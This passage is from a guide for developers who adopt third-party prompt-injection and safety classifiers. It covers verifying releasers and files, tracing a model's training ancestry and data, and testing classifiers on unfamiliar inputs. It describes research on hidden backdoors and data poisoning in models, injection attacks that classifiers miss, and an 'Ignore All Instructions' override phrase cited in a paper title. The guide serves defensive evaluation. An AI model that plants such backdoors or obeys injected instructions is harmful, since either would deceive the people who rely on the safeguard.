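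Waiting a week before installing new releases also helps, and would have protected users from both the fake Privacy Filter and the infected versions of LiteLLM. It isn't a complete defence, since HiddenLayer found a nearly identical loader in six repositories another account had uploaded on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier.

An account name can pass from a model's maker to someone else. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts. They looked for such names in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, registered some, uploaded models under the old titles and gained access to the machines that ran them. Google has since begun scanning daily for abandoned models.

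A merger or sale creates a similar opening. Hugging Face redirects requests from a model's old address to its new one, so adopters don't notice the move. If the original owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops working and adopters receive the stranger's files. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names written into thousands of open-source projects. A releaser who moves or renames a safeguard should keep control of the old name. The developer of PIGuard, a prompt-injection classifier formerly called InjecGuard, has kept the original repository available for people whose code still refers to it.

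### The files

Once satisfied about the person, the adopter checks that the files are the ones this person published. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and cryptographers designed the method so that nobody could feasibly make another file with the same string.

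A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not who made them. If the adopter takes the hash from the download page, an attacker who controls that page can replace both the file and the hash. Hashes are more useful when the releaser also posts them elsewhere, or when the adopter records them during vetting. The adopter can then use the recorded hash to pin the safeguard to the version it tested, which wasn't possible with the movable tags in the Trivy attack. Pinning is also a good defence against a re-registered name, because the new owner can't serve different files under the old hash.

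A digital signature ties the files to an identity. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Most individuals are bad at keeping secret keys safe for years, so Sigstore, a free signing service, lets them sign with an existing login instead. Sigstore's model-signing tool first hashes every file in the model's repository and lists the hashes in a manifest, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that to verify the signature, the adopter must supply the identity they expect and the login provider that vouches for it.

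Adopters can easily overlook the need to supply the expected signer's identity. Whoever ran Open-OSS could have validly signed the fake Privacy Filter as Open-OSS. The check would then have passed for an adopter who copied that identity from the model card and failed for one who entered OpenAI's. A valid signature also shows only who signed. A careless developer can sign a classifier that misses half of all attacks, and a thief with the developer's login can sign malware.

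An attestation is a signed statement about how somebody produced a file, such as which code ran on which data. For ordinary software, a build service can sign a statement that it compiled a program from its public code. Such a statement might have exposed the xz backdoor, since the release included code that was not in the repository. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) lists several research tools for attesting to how models were produced. One of them, AIBoMGen, signs a record during training that includes hashes of the data and details of the computing environment.

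An attestation's independence depends on who produces it. If a developer trains a classifier on a laptop and uses the same laptop to sign the record, an adopter still has to trust the developer. Some of the research tools use special hardware to make attestations harder to forge. Even a truthful attestation doesn't show whether the training data was any good.

The file format also matters, because loading some models can run code. Pickle, a long-standing Python format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call functions already on the machine, so a malicious file can take over a computer before the model has classified anything. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF hold only data.

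Pickle files are still common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The owners of those 929 repositories included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a Pickle file is not a sign of bad intent.

Hugging Face scans these files for dangerous code, but the results are hard to act on. Of the 8,859 files with a valid scan result, the hub had labelled 5,840 "safe", 21 "unsafe" and 2,998, about a third, "caution". In a separate test, PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Scanners also miss malicious files. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners on malicious files packed so that a machine-learning framework would load them but a scanner would not find the dangerous part, and none of the three could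 process them. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. A releaser can avoid these problems by publishing in Safetensors, as astoreyai and Protect AI do, and an adopter can set Hugging Face's library to refuse any other format.

A safe file format protects only against malicious code in the weights file, so it would not have stopped the malware in the fake Privacy Filter, which was in a script next to the model. Of the six related repositories that HiddenLayer found, five had GGUF in their names.

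Some models can't run without custom code from their own repository. Hugging Face's library won't run that code unless the adopter turns on a setting called "trust remote code". *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) counted 36,697 such repositories among 2.1 million on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. An automatic checker raised at least one warning for 7.7% of them, but nearly four in five of the warnings concerned a minor matter of programming style. The malware scanners popular with model hubs reported nothing in the code that runs on loading, but they mainly examine weights files, so a repository can show a clean scan even if nobody has checked its Python code.

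Some safeguards need this permission. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page for *PIGuard*, the classifier comes with its own code, and Mozilla.ai's library turns on the setting by default. A developer who uses the library therefore lets a stranger's code run inside the agent without choosing to. There is no sign of anything wrong with PIGuard's code, but the adopter should still read it, which is feasible because such files are usually short. The adopter should also pin the version, because otherwise the setting also allows code uploaded later by the releaser, or by someone with the releaser's password, to run.

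### Signing and bills of materials in 2026

Signing a model has become practical, though few small developers seem to do it. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, introduced a common specification, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and the foundation's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NGC and Google's Kaggle have integrated the specification. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has since published a guide for model producers and users.

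All of these are large organisations. An individual would use a free tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which its developers still classified as alpha, an early stage of development, when they released it in October 2025. There seems to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face, but figures for ordinary code give a rough idea of how slowly signing spreads. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion recorded changes to software projects and found signatures on 17.59%, mostly from prominent or security-conscious developers. Few adopters can realistically reject every unsigned safeguard, but they can ask the releaser to sign the next version.

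A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, and an AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of minimum elements in seven groups. The group for models has 13 entries, including the producer, version, hash, licence and a description, which should cover the model's known limitations and the models it was derived from. The list is voluntary, and ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The guidance acknowledges that a bill of materials alone is "not sufficient" and needs to feed into tools that track vulnerabilities (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*).

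In practice, these lists often lack the information a safeguard's adopter most needs. Erfan and colleagues generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, which were all those with more than 100 downloads out of some 2.9 million. The required structural fields were always complete, since software fills them in. Fields for limitations, safety risks and a meaningful description were often weak or missing, because the software can only collect what the releaser wrote.

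No one normally checks what the releaser wrote in an AI bill of materials, either. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that the two main formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. Sharif proposes a chain of signed attestations from the training data onward. This is one person's proposal and not a standard, so for now these claims are mostly unverified.

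### The ancestry

Hardly anyone trains a safety classifier from scratch. For example, Microsoft trained a general language model called DeBERTa, Protect AI trained it further to recognise prompt injection, and astoreyai then trained Protect AI's classifier on 546 examples from a public dataset. That last step took 56 seconds on an ordinary processor. It went through the data three times, 16 examples at a time, making about 105 small adjustments to a model with about 184 million parameters.

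Those adjustments more than doubled recall on the related test set. But nearly everything else about the classifier comes from its parents, and an adopter who reads only astoreyai's card will miss much of it. The card names the parent but leaves out Protect AI's warnings about jailbreaks, languages other than English, and false alarms on system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model). It reports that an ensemble of this classifier and other detectors had 100% recall on 79 jailbreak prompts, but it doesn't give the classifier's own score. An adopter who installs the classifier alone should assume that it still has the parent's weakness on jailbreaks until a test shows otherwise.

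astoreyai names the dataset with the 546 examples, but the training data for the Protect AI model it built on is harder to trace. Protect AI's card sorts 22 public datasets by licence but names only seven of them in that summary, and the company added injections of its own. The card also describes six datasets as "No License (public domain)", although work published without a licence is normally still under copyright. When a user asked for details in timesler's *Details of training dataset(s)*, someone from the team replied that they "maintain a balance between transparency and confidentiality". A security company may have good reasons for this, because attackers could study the data too. But astoreyai can't pass on information that Protect AI has withheld, and neither can anyone who builds on astoreyai's version.

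HikmaAI compressed the same classifier to half its size without retraining it, and its model card refers readers to Protect AI's card for the training details. Compression rounds the weights, which may change some verdicts, but HikmaAI's card compares the two versions only on size and speed. The compressed file also has a different hash, so an adopter can't check it against the original by comparing hashes. Someone has to repeat the compression, or run both versions on the same texts and compare the scores.

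The adopter should follow the chain of parent models upward, reading each model card, until it reaches an organisation willing to vouch for the rest. The releaser should give the parent's exact version and copy its known limits into the new card. This takes a few minutes, and the releaser has presumably read those limits already.

astoreyai's short training run also makes a stronger check possible. The card gives the parent model, dataset, batch size, learning rate and number of passes. With the random seed and the script, an adopter could repeat the last step in about a minute and see whether the result behaves the same way. No signature offers as much evidence about that step, though the repeated run would say nothing about Protect AI's part.

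### The training data

NudeNet was a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image-hosting services and pornography sites. Researchers used it to develop nudity detectors, and many more used a ready-made classifier trained on it. The dataset had been available for download on the Academic Torrents website since June 2019.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs a system for finding known abuse images online, examined the collection. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the Centre reports finding nearly 680 images that it knows or suspects to be child sexual abuse material or other abusive images of minors. More than 120 showed victims the authorities had identified or already knew of. The Centre did not look for abuse images that were new to it, so the number may be higher. The images were removed after the Centre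 sent a removal notice.

These images made up about one in a thousand, too few to change a classifier's accuracy much, so test scores would not have revealed them. A lone developer could not easily have found them by looking, either. Viewing 700,000 images at one a second takes 194 hours, and the developer would still have to guess people's ages. The matching tools that recognise known victims depend on databases that are closed to the public.

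Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, uploaded the dataset to Google Drive without knowing what was in it, and Google suspended Russo's accounts. Russo reported the dataset to child-protection organisations, which led to its removal, but remained locked out for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. A repost of the article says Google reinstated the account only after a reporter asked about it.

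Many people built on NudeNet without noticing a problem. The Centre found over 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. Using the classifier did not require holding any abuse images, because it is a file of numbers. But those 29 works still depend on material that nobody should have collected, and an outsider who wants to examine the classifier's training data now risks the same trouble as Russo.

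This complicates the usual advice to publish training data, which is sound for text attacks. For sexual images, a releaser should have a qualified organisation screen the data before anyone trains on it, then publish the sources, the screening date and the screener's name. The Centre recommends working with organisations that can verify images and giving users a way to report abusive ones. An adopter should ask for the screening record and should not download the images to check them.

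Keeping the images private doesn't solve the problem either. The problem in NudeNet took six years to discover, but someone could discover it because the dataset was public. Nobody outside Falcons AI can run the same check on the images behind its detector.

### What inspection cannot find

The weights could contain a backdoor even if the releaser is real, the signature is valid and the data looks clean. For example, an injection classifier could give a low score to any email that contains a secret pattern. Testing would reveal this only if someone happened to try that pattern.

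In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings no practical test can find a backdoor planted by whoever trained the model. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a way to change a few digits in the requested amount so that the bank always approves the loan.

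One of their constructions works on any classifier. The dishonest trainer adds a component that treats part of the input as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves as before. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. If the check were 128 bits long, a random input would pass about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries, so the bank would be very unlikely to find a difference by testing. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure and that the bank can only submit inputs and observe answers. Someone who could examine the model's internals might notice the extra component.

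The other constructions stay hidden even from someone with the full weights and training data. The dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure on honest data but tampers with the random numbers that start it off. Telling the resulting model from an honest one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. But the proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random features, and people don't train prompt-injection classifiers in either way today. The proofs therefore don't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a DeBERTa model, though nobody has proved that it's impossible.

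The 2022 paper shows that versions of the signature-based backdoor can survive further training, so astoreyai's 105 adjustments would not guarantee the removal of a backdoor in the parent. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it. Whether this works depends on the pattern that the true labels follow, and an adopter can't assume that the labels for prompt injection follow a suitable one.

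Who planted the backdoor matters a great deal. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. For the backdoor to work, the training procedure has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the attacker's backdoor makes mistakes on at most 5% of triggers and 5% of other inputs, the defender's rule will have an error rate of at most 5% too. Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

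An honest releaser who unknowingly downloads data with poisoned labels is thus in a better position than the theory of undetectable backdoors suggests. But the defender still needs examples of the trigger, which an adopter who has never seen the attack won't have. A dishonest releaser can also choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly, and Kaneko's proof doesn't cover either case. This is another reason the releaser's identity matters, since it may be the only evidence that a safeguard is free of the kind of backdoor that is hardest to find.

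Checking the data also has limits. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, some of which had a mark in the corner and the wrong label. The classifier misread about 10% of other digits that had the mark. After the researchers added thousands of correctly labelled digits without the mark, it misread about 60%. They saw the same pattern in language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

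They attribute this to the contrast that the clean examples provide. If every example of a task has both the mark and the bad label, the data doesn't show whether the label goes with the task or the mark. Adding examples of the task without the mark leads the model to connect the bad label with the mark. A releaser who combines many public datasets, as Protect AI did with 22, could therefore test each one separately, find nothing and still end up with a backdoor. It is better to examine the final mixture and test the model trained on all of it. Clarke and colleagues did not study safety classifiers, so it is unknown how often this would happen by accident or through a real attack.

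The ordinary checks are still worth doing. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter used a script that anyone could have opened and read, and most attackers will presumably keep using easy methods as long as those methods work. Adopters can't rule out a hidden backdoor, but they can limit the damage it could do by running the safeguard without access to the internet or passwords, and by restricting the agent's permissions as tightly as they would if there were no safeguard.

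### A provenance record

A lone releaser doesn't need to produce a full bill of materials. The record below combines the most useful entries from the G7 list with a few that suit a small safeguard, and it should fit on one page. The releaser should enter "unknown" for anything they don't know, since that is more useful to an adopter than a blank.

| Entry | What the releaser writes | What the adopter does |
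|---|---|---|
| Releaser | Name or long-standing pseudonym, links to other accounts, contact for security reports | Follow the links in both directions and send a question |
| Version | Version number, date and the repository's fingerprint for that release | Pin the safeguard to that fingerprint |
| Files | SHA-256 hash of every file, also posted on a second site | Recompute the hashes and compare |
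| Signature | Signing identity and login provider, or "unsigned" | Verify against the identity found independently |
| Format and code | Weights format, and any code the model needs to run | Refuse Pickle where possible and read the code |
| Parent model | Exact version, and what the releaser changed | Read the parent's record, then its parent's |
| Training data | Name, version, licence and size of each dataset, with a description of anything private | Look up the public datasets and ask about the gaps |
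| Screening | Who examined the data, for what, and whether they examined the final mixture | Ask for the results, and never download sexual images to check |
| Training steps | Script, settings and random seed | Repeat the run if it is cheap |
| Known limits | The safeguard's own limits and those of its parent | Compare them with the inputs the safeguard will meet |

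## Testing whether the classifier works on the inputs it will meet

An adopter who has traced where a classifier came from still doesn't know how well it works. Model cards usually report excellent scores. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* reports an accuracy of 0.9999 and a recall of 0.9997 for the first injection classifier from Laiyer.ai, which later became part of Protect AI. Accuracy is the share of all inputs, harmful or harmless, that a classifier labels correctly, so this one made about one mistake in every 10,000 texts.

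In 2025 Mozilla.ai ran the same classifier on 11,250 emails that contained injections. Recall was 0.02, so the classifier missed about 98 of every 100 attacks (*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*). On injections hidden in tables, recall rounded to zero. The two results are consistent because they come from very different texts.

### How a true score can mislead

Developers usually test a classifier on a random sample of their labelled texts and train it on the rest. The test texts are new to the classifier, but they come from the same sources as the training texts. Suppose one source is 5,000 attacks that a few people wrote from a handful of templates, and another is 10,000 homework questions. A classifier can label nearly all of them correctly by learning what each source looks like, but that will not help it recognize an attack in an email from a stranger.

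Laiyer.ai trained the classifier on a combination of several public datasets, with about 30% injections and 70% ordinary prompts. It warned in the model card that the classifier might do badly on styles of text or topics missing from this training data. Mozilla.ai's emails and tables seem to have been text of this kind.

Protect AI reported that the next version of the classifier was 99.93% accurate on the company's own evaluation set and 95.25% accurate on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used in training. The older classifier scored 94.8% on those 20,000 prompts, which is one mistake in every 19 texts instead of one in 10,000. A result on outside data is much more useful, and few releasers publish one. But it depends on which datasets the releaser picked, and the card doesn't name them.

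Mozilla.ai's test has a weakness too, because a classifier could have scored well on it by flagging everything that looked like an email. The attacks came from BIPIA, a public benchmark of injections placed in emails, tables and other documents. Mozilla.ai had no harmless emails to go with them, so it used harmless chatbot prompts from another dataset. The deepset classifier caught every attack in the emails, but its precision of 0.64 means it also flagged about 56% of the harmless prompts.

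### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this kind of testing exaggerates a classifier's performance. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The texts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, injections in emails and tool results, and ordinary emails and questions. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B, processed each text, and a simple statistical classifier then used the model's internal activity at the end of the text to judge whether the text was malicious.

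Fomin's main measure was AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC does not depend on any threshold, so it shows how well a classifier ranks texts but not how many it will flag.

Fomin first ran the usual test, dividing all the texts at random into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until every part had been the test set. The AUC was 0.996. Then Fomin ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, in which the classifier trains on every dataset except one and the tester scores it on the missing one:

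LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on D without Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

Here D is the whole collection, Dᵢ is the dataset left out, f is the resulting classifier and Metric is the tester's chosen score. The tester repeats this for each dataset. Fomin did it 17 times, after merging one very small dataset into a similar one, and the AUC over all the held-out texts was 0.912. The classifier now ranked a harmless text above a malicious one in about 88 pairs out of 1,000, compared with 4 before.

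The same thing happened with three other language models:

| Language model | AUC with a random split | AUC with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the published figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. All four models look equally good on a random split, so an adopter could not have told from those results that the two Qwen models would do much worse on unfamiliar data.

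Results for single datasets varied far more than these averages. When Fomin left business emails from the energy company Enron out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 17% of them. When it had trained on other Enron emails, it flagged under 1%. It caught 55.8% of the jailbreaks in a multilingual set. A classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of one set of injected tool results, while one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

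Fomin suspected that classifiers were taking a shortcut by recognising which dataset a text came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious texts and five only harmless ones, so for those texts the dataset determines the label. Another classifier could identify a text's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin also looked at the 50 features (patterns in the language model's activity) that counted most towards the verdict. When a single dataset was left out, 28% of these features lost at least half their weight in the Llama classifier, and 44% did in the Gemma one.

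This doesn't prove that shortcuts cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. The size of the gap matters more to an adopter than its cause.

Later in the paper, Fomin tested two ready-made classifiers on the same collection:

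| Share flagged | Protect AI, version 2 | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0% | 99.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| Injections in emails, documents and tool results | 8.0% | over 99.9% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless texts | 4.2% | 82.4% |

Protect AI shouldn't be blamed for the zero, because it built its classifier to find injections, not harmful requests in general. The 8% is harder to excuse, because the classifier is meant to catch injections and had a recall of 99.74% in Protect AI's own test on outside data. The deepset classifier caught almost everything, but it also flagged four in five harmless texts. Fomin did not retrain either classifier, and some of the test texts may have been in their training data, in which case the results on new text would be worse.

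A leave-one-dataset-out test requires retraining the classifier once for each dataset, so the releaser should run it. This takes little time for a small project. Alvi's training run used four public datasets and took 28 minutes, so four more runs would take less than two hours.

An adopter can't usually retrain someone else's classifier, but can test it on a dataset that neither its releaser nor the makers of its parent models used. This requires checking what data was used for every model it was built from. For example, astoreyai published results on five datasets for an ensemble that includes its classifier. Recall was 98.7% on one of them, a set of 1,044 prompts labelled "jackhhao". But Protect AI lists a jailbreak dataset from an account called jackhhao among the training data for the parent model of astoreyai's classifier. If it's the same dataset, part of the ensemble had already been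 trained on the test data.

Even a proper leave-one-dataset-out score can be too high if the datasets resemble each other. When Fomin left out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%.

### New attacks and unfamiliar formats

Writing new test prompts avoids overlap with old datasets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared safety classifiers from large companies on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8% on the new ones, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

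The sample is small, and Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points either way. All but 10 of the new prompts were harmful, so the new set mostly measures recall, while scores on the public set also depended on leaving harmless prompts alone. Young also wrote prompts that seemed likely to succeed. These differences make the cause of the 57-point fall uncertain, but the fall is too large for the margin of error to explain.

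The length and language of the texts can affect a classifier's performance as much as what the texts ask for. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a classifier trained for a competition to label records of an AI system's reasoning as safe or unsafe. Its macro F1, the average across labels of a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the competition's test set. The training records were all in one language and typically ran to 8,000 characters or more, while the test records averaged 424 characters and came in over 15 languages. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored lower in validation (0.793) but higher on the test set (0.500), so choosing by validation score would have selected the classifier that did worse on the test.

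Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 released injection detectors on the results that tools return to an agent in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs, then measured the share of attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, the benchmark on which Mozilla.ai had recommended it, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

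PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu tested it only on BIPIA attacks that were not among them, so memorised attacks don't explain the high score. But the training and test inputs had the same form, as both were complete emails, tables and code answers with an instruction inserted. PIGuard had also been trained on 53 of the 62 attacks Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts. In τ-bench, the attacks appeared inside tool results, and PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs with an attack it had been trained on and 55.8% of those with a new one, so training on the attack text gave it no advantage there.

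The best detector in both environments, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the attacks in one and 100% in the other. Liu found no overlap between the tests and the detector's agent-related training data, but that data did consist of documents and tool results with planted instructions. An adopter should therefore look for a classifier trained on inputs of the same form as those it will screen.

Safeguards from well-resourced organizations also have trouble with unfamiliar data. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open safeguards from IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI on 13 public datasets. With each dataset weighted equally, their average accuracy was 58% to 69%, and they missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 49%, though it works from written rules and might have done better with different ones.

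### What the percentages mean in use

A recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% sound good. Suppose an adopter screens 100,000 inputs and 100 of them are attacks, a base rate of 0.1%. The classifier catches 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless inputs, which is 999 false alarms. Of the 1,089 flagged inputs, only 90 are attacks, so precision is about 8%. In general, with base rate b, recall R and false positive rate F:

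precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

At a base rate of 0.1%, the precision of astoreyai's classifier would fall from the 98% in its own test to about 4%.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) uses the same example of 100,000 cases to show that reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision from 8% to 47%. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add less than one percentage point to precision. The adopter can also raise the base rate by checking only risky moments, such as the step before a payment, though the guard then can't stop anything that happens earlier. Since nobody knows the base rate exactly, the paper recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible values.

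An agent runs many checks in a single task. If a guard with a false positive rate of 1% makes 50 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.1% per check.

Real false alarms aren't independent, because the same kind of harmless text tends to trigger them repeatedly. In Liu's evaluation, AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks produced 339 tool results, about 3.5 per task. The second version of Protect AI's classifier flagged 30.1% of these results. Assuming every task had the average number of results, the formula predicts that this would stop about 71% of tasks, and the classifier actually stopped 69.1%. PIGuard flagged almost the same share of results, 29.5%, but stopped only 59.8% of tasks because its false alarms were concentrated in fewer tasks. The formula works for a first estimate,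 but an adopter with recorded tasks should count how many the guard would have stopped.

The size of the test set limits what any score can show. If a classifier misses a share m of attacks, the chance that it catches all of n test attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably possible, known as the 95% upper bound:

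m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Alvi deserves credit for including in the card the number of examples in each category, which this calculation requires and many cards leave out. The classifier scored perfectly on 26 jailbreaks, 12 attempts to extract a system prompt and 92 direct injections. Those scores are compatible with miss rates of up to nearly 11% on jailbreaks, about 22% on extraction attempts and about 3% on direct injections.

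It takes 59 examples without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 5%, and 299 to show that it is under 1%. The same numbers apply to false alarms on harmless inputs. If there are some errors, a standard confidence interval gives the range of plausible rates. astoreyai's 49 catches out of 60 are compatible with a true recall of about 70% to 89%, and its one false alarm in 56 with a false positive rate of up to about 9%. These calculations assume that the examples are independent and resemble the inputs the classifier will meet, so 60 rewordings of one attack are much weaker evidence than 60 different attacks.

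### Over-blocking

A classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall, so testing on attacks alone is never enough. Harmless inputs can also help explain why a classifier misses attacks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes sending requests to two text-only safeguards through a channel they could not read. Both blocked none of 100 harmful requests and none of 200 harmless ones. The harmless results showed that the safeguards were giving the same answer to everything, rather than missing unusually difficult attacks.

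Over-blocking is often worst on harmless text that resembles an attack, and it may not show up in an overall score. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained an injection classifier that had an F1 above 0.98 and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in its ordinary test set. When they gave it 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mentioned security, instructions or similar topics, it flagged 31% of them. Such a guard would block a good deal of a security consultant's ordinary work.

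Changing the threshold did not fix this. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three kinds of classifier, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging 10% or less of these prompts. The best average result was about 23% flagged. In one version they examined closely, most of the wrongly flagged texts scored above 0.9, so they were not borderline cases. Training on extra harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written, but most of the false alarms on prompts from the public collections remained. A releaser who fixes over-blocking should therefore check the fix on text from somebody else.

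A single word can be enough to make a classifier flag a harmless prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite classifier flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts containing one word typical of injections and 10.6% of those containing three.

These deliberately difficult prompts don't show how often a guard will interrupt normal work, so releasers should report results on ordinary traffic separately. In *PGuard* (2026), different versions of the classifier flagged 6% to 15% of harmless requests chosen to look harmful, but about 4% to 5% of ordinary ones. A bank's customer-service agent will mostly receive ordinary requests, while a tool for security researchers may mostly receive harmless requests that look harmful.

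In some fields, ordinary documents look like attacks. Contracts, for example, are full of commands and clauses that override other clauses. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested 11 guards on contracts with injected instructions and found none usable. Several, including Protect AI's second version and deepset's classifier, flagged nearly everything, while Meta's Prompt Guard models flagged almost nothing. None was clearly better than a simple search for suspicious phrases.

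### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers come with a threshold of 0.5, which treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. They rarely are. With b, R and F as before, and with M as the cost of a missed attack and A as the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost per input is:

b(1 − R)M + (1 − b)FA

Suppose a low threshold gives a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, while a high one gives 70% and 0.1%. On 100,000 inputs that include 100 attacks, the low threshold misses 10 attacks and raises 999 false alarms, while the high one misses 30 attacks and raises about 100 false alarms. The high threshold avoids 899 false alarms but misses 20 more attacks, so it is better only if a missed attack does less harm than about 45 false alarms.

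For the freelancer whose agent reads email, a false alarm might take a minute to read. Losing ten invoices to a stranger is far worse than losing 45 minutes, so the low threshold is better. If each false alarm stopped an overnight job and wasted a day, the high threshold might be better. The calculation doesn't account for people who see eleven false alarms for every real attack and may stop reading the alarms, which could matter a lot.

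When the consequences of errors are hard to estimate, the adopter can start by deciding how many false alarms it can tolerate. *PromptShield* (2025) recommends choosing a threshold for injection detectors this way. With 1,000 harmless inputs and a limit of 1%, the adopter sorts the scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold just above the eleventh, so that at most ten inputs raise a false alarm. The adopter then measures recall at that threshold. If recall is too low, the classifier isn't good enough for the job.

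A classifier's recall at a low false positive rate can fall even as its overall accuracy rises. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), letting models reason before answering improved their overall accuracy at detecting unsafe text. But at a false positive rate of 1%, reasoning reduced one safety classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

A threshold chosen on someone else's data may not work on the adopter's. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, chose thresholds meant to limit false positives to 5% on one set of images and text. On another set, the average false positive rate was above 5% for every method they tried. Thresholds may not carry over to a retrained classifier, either. When Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times with different random starting points, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to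 0.904.

### A test plan for the adopter

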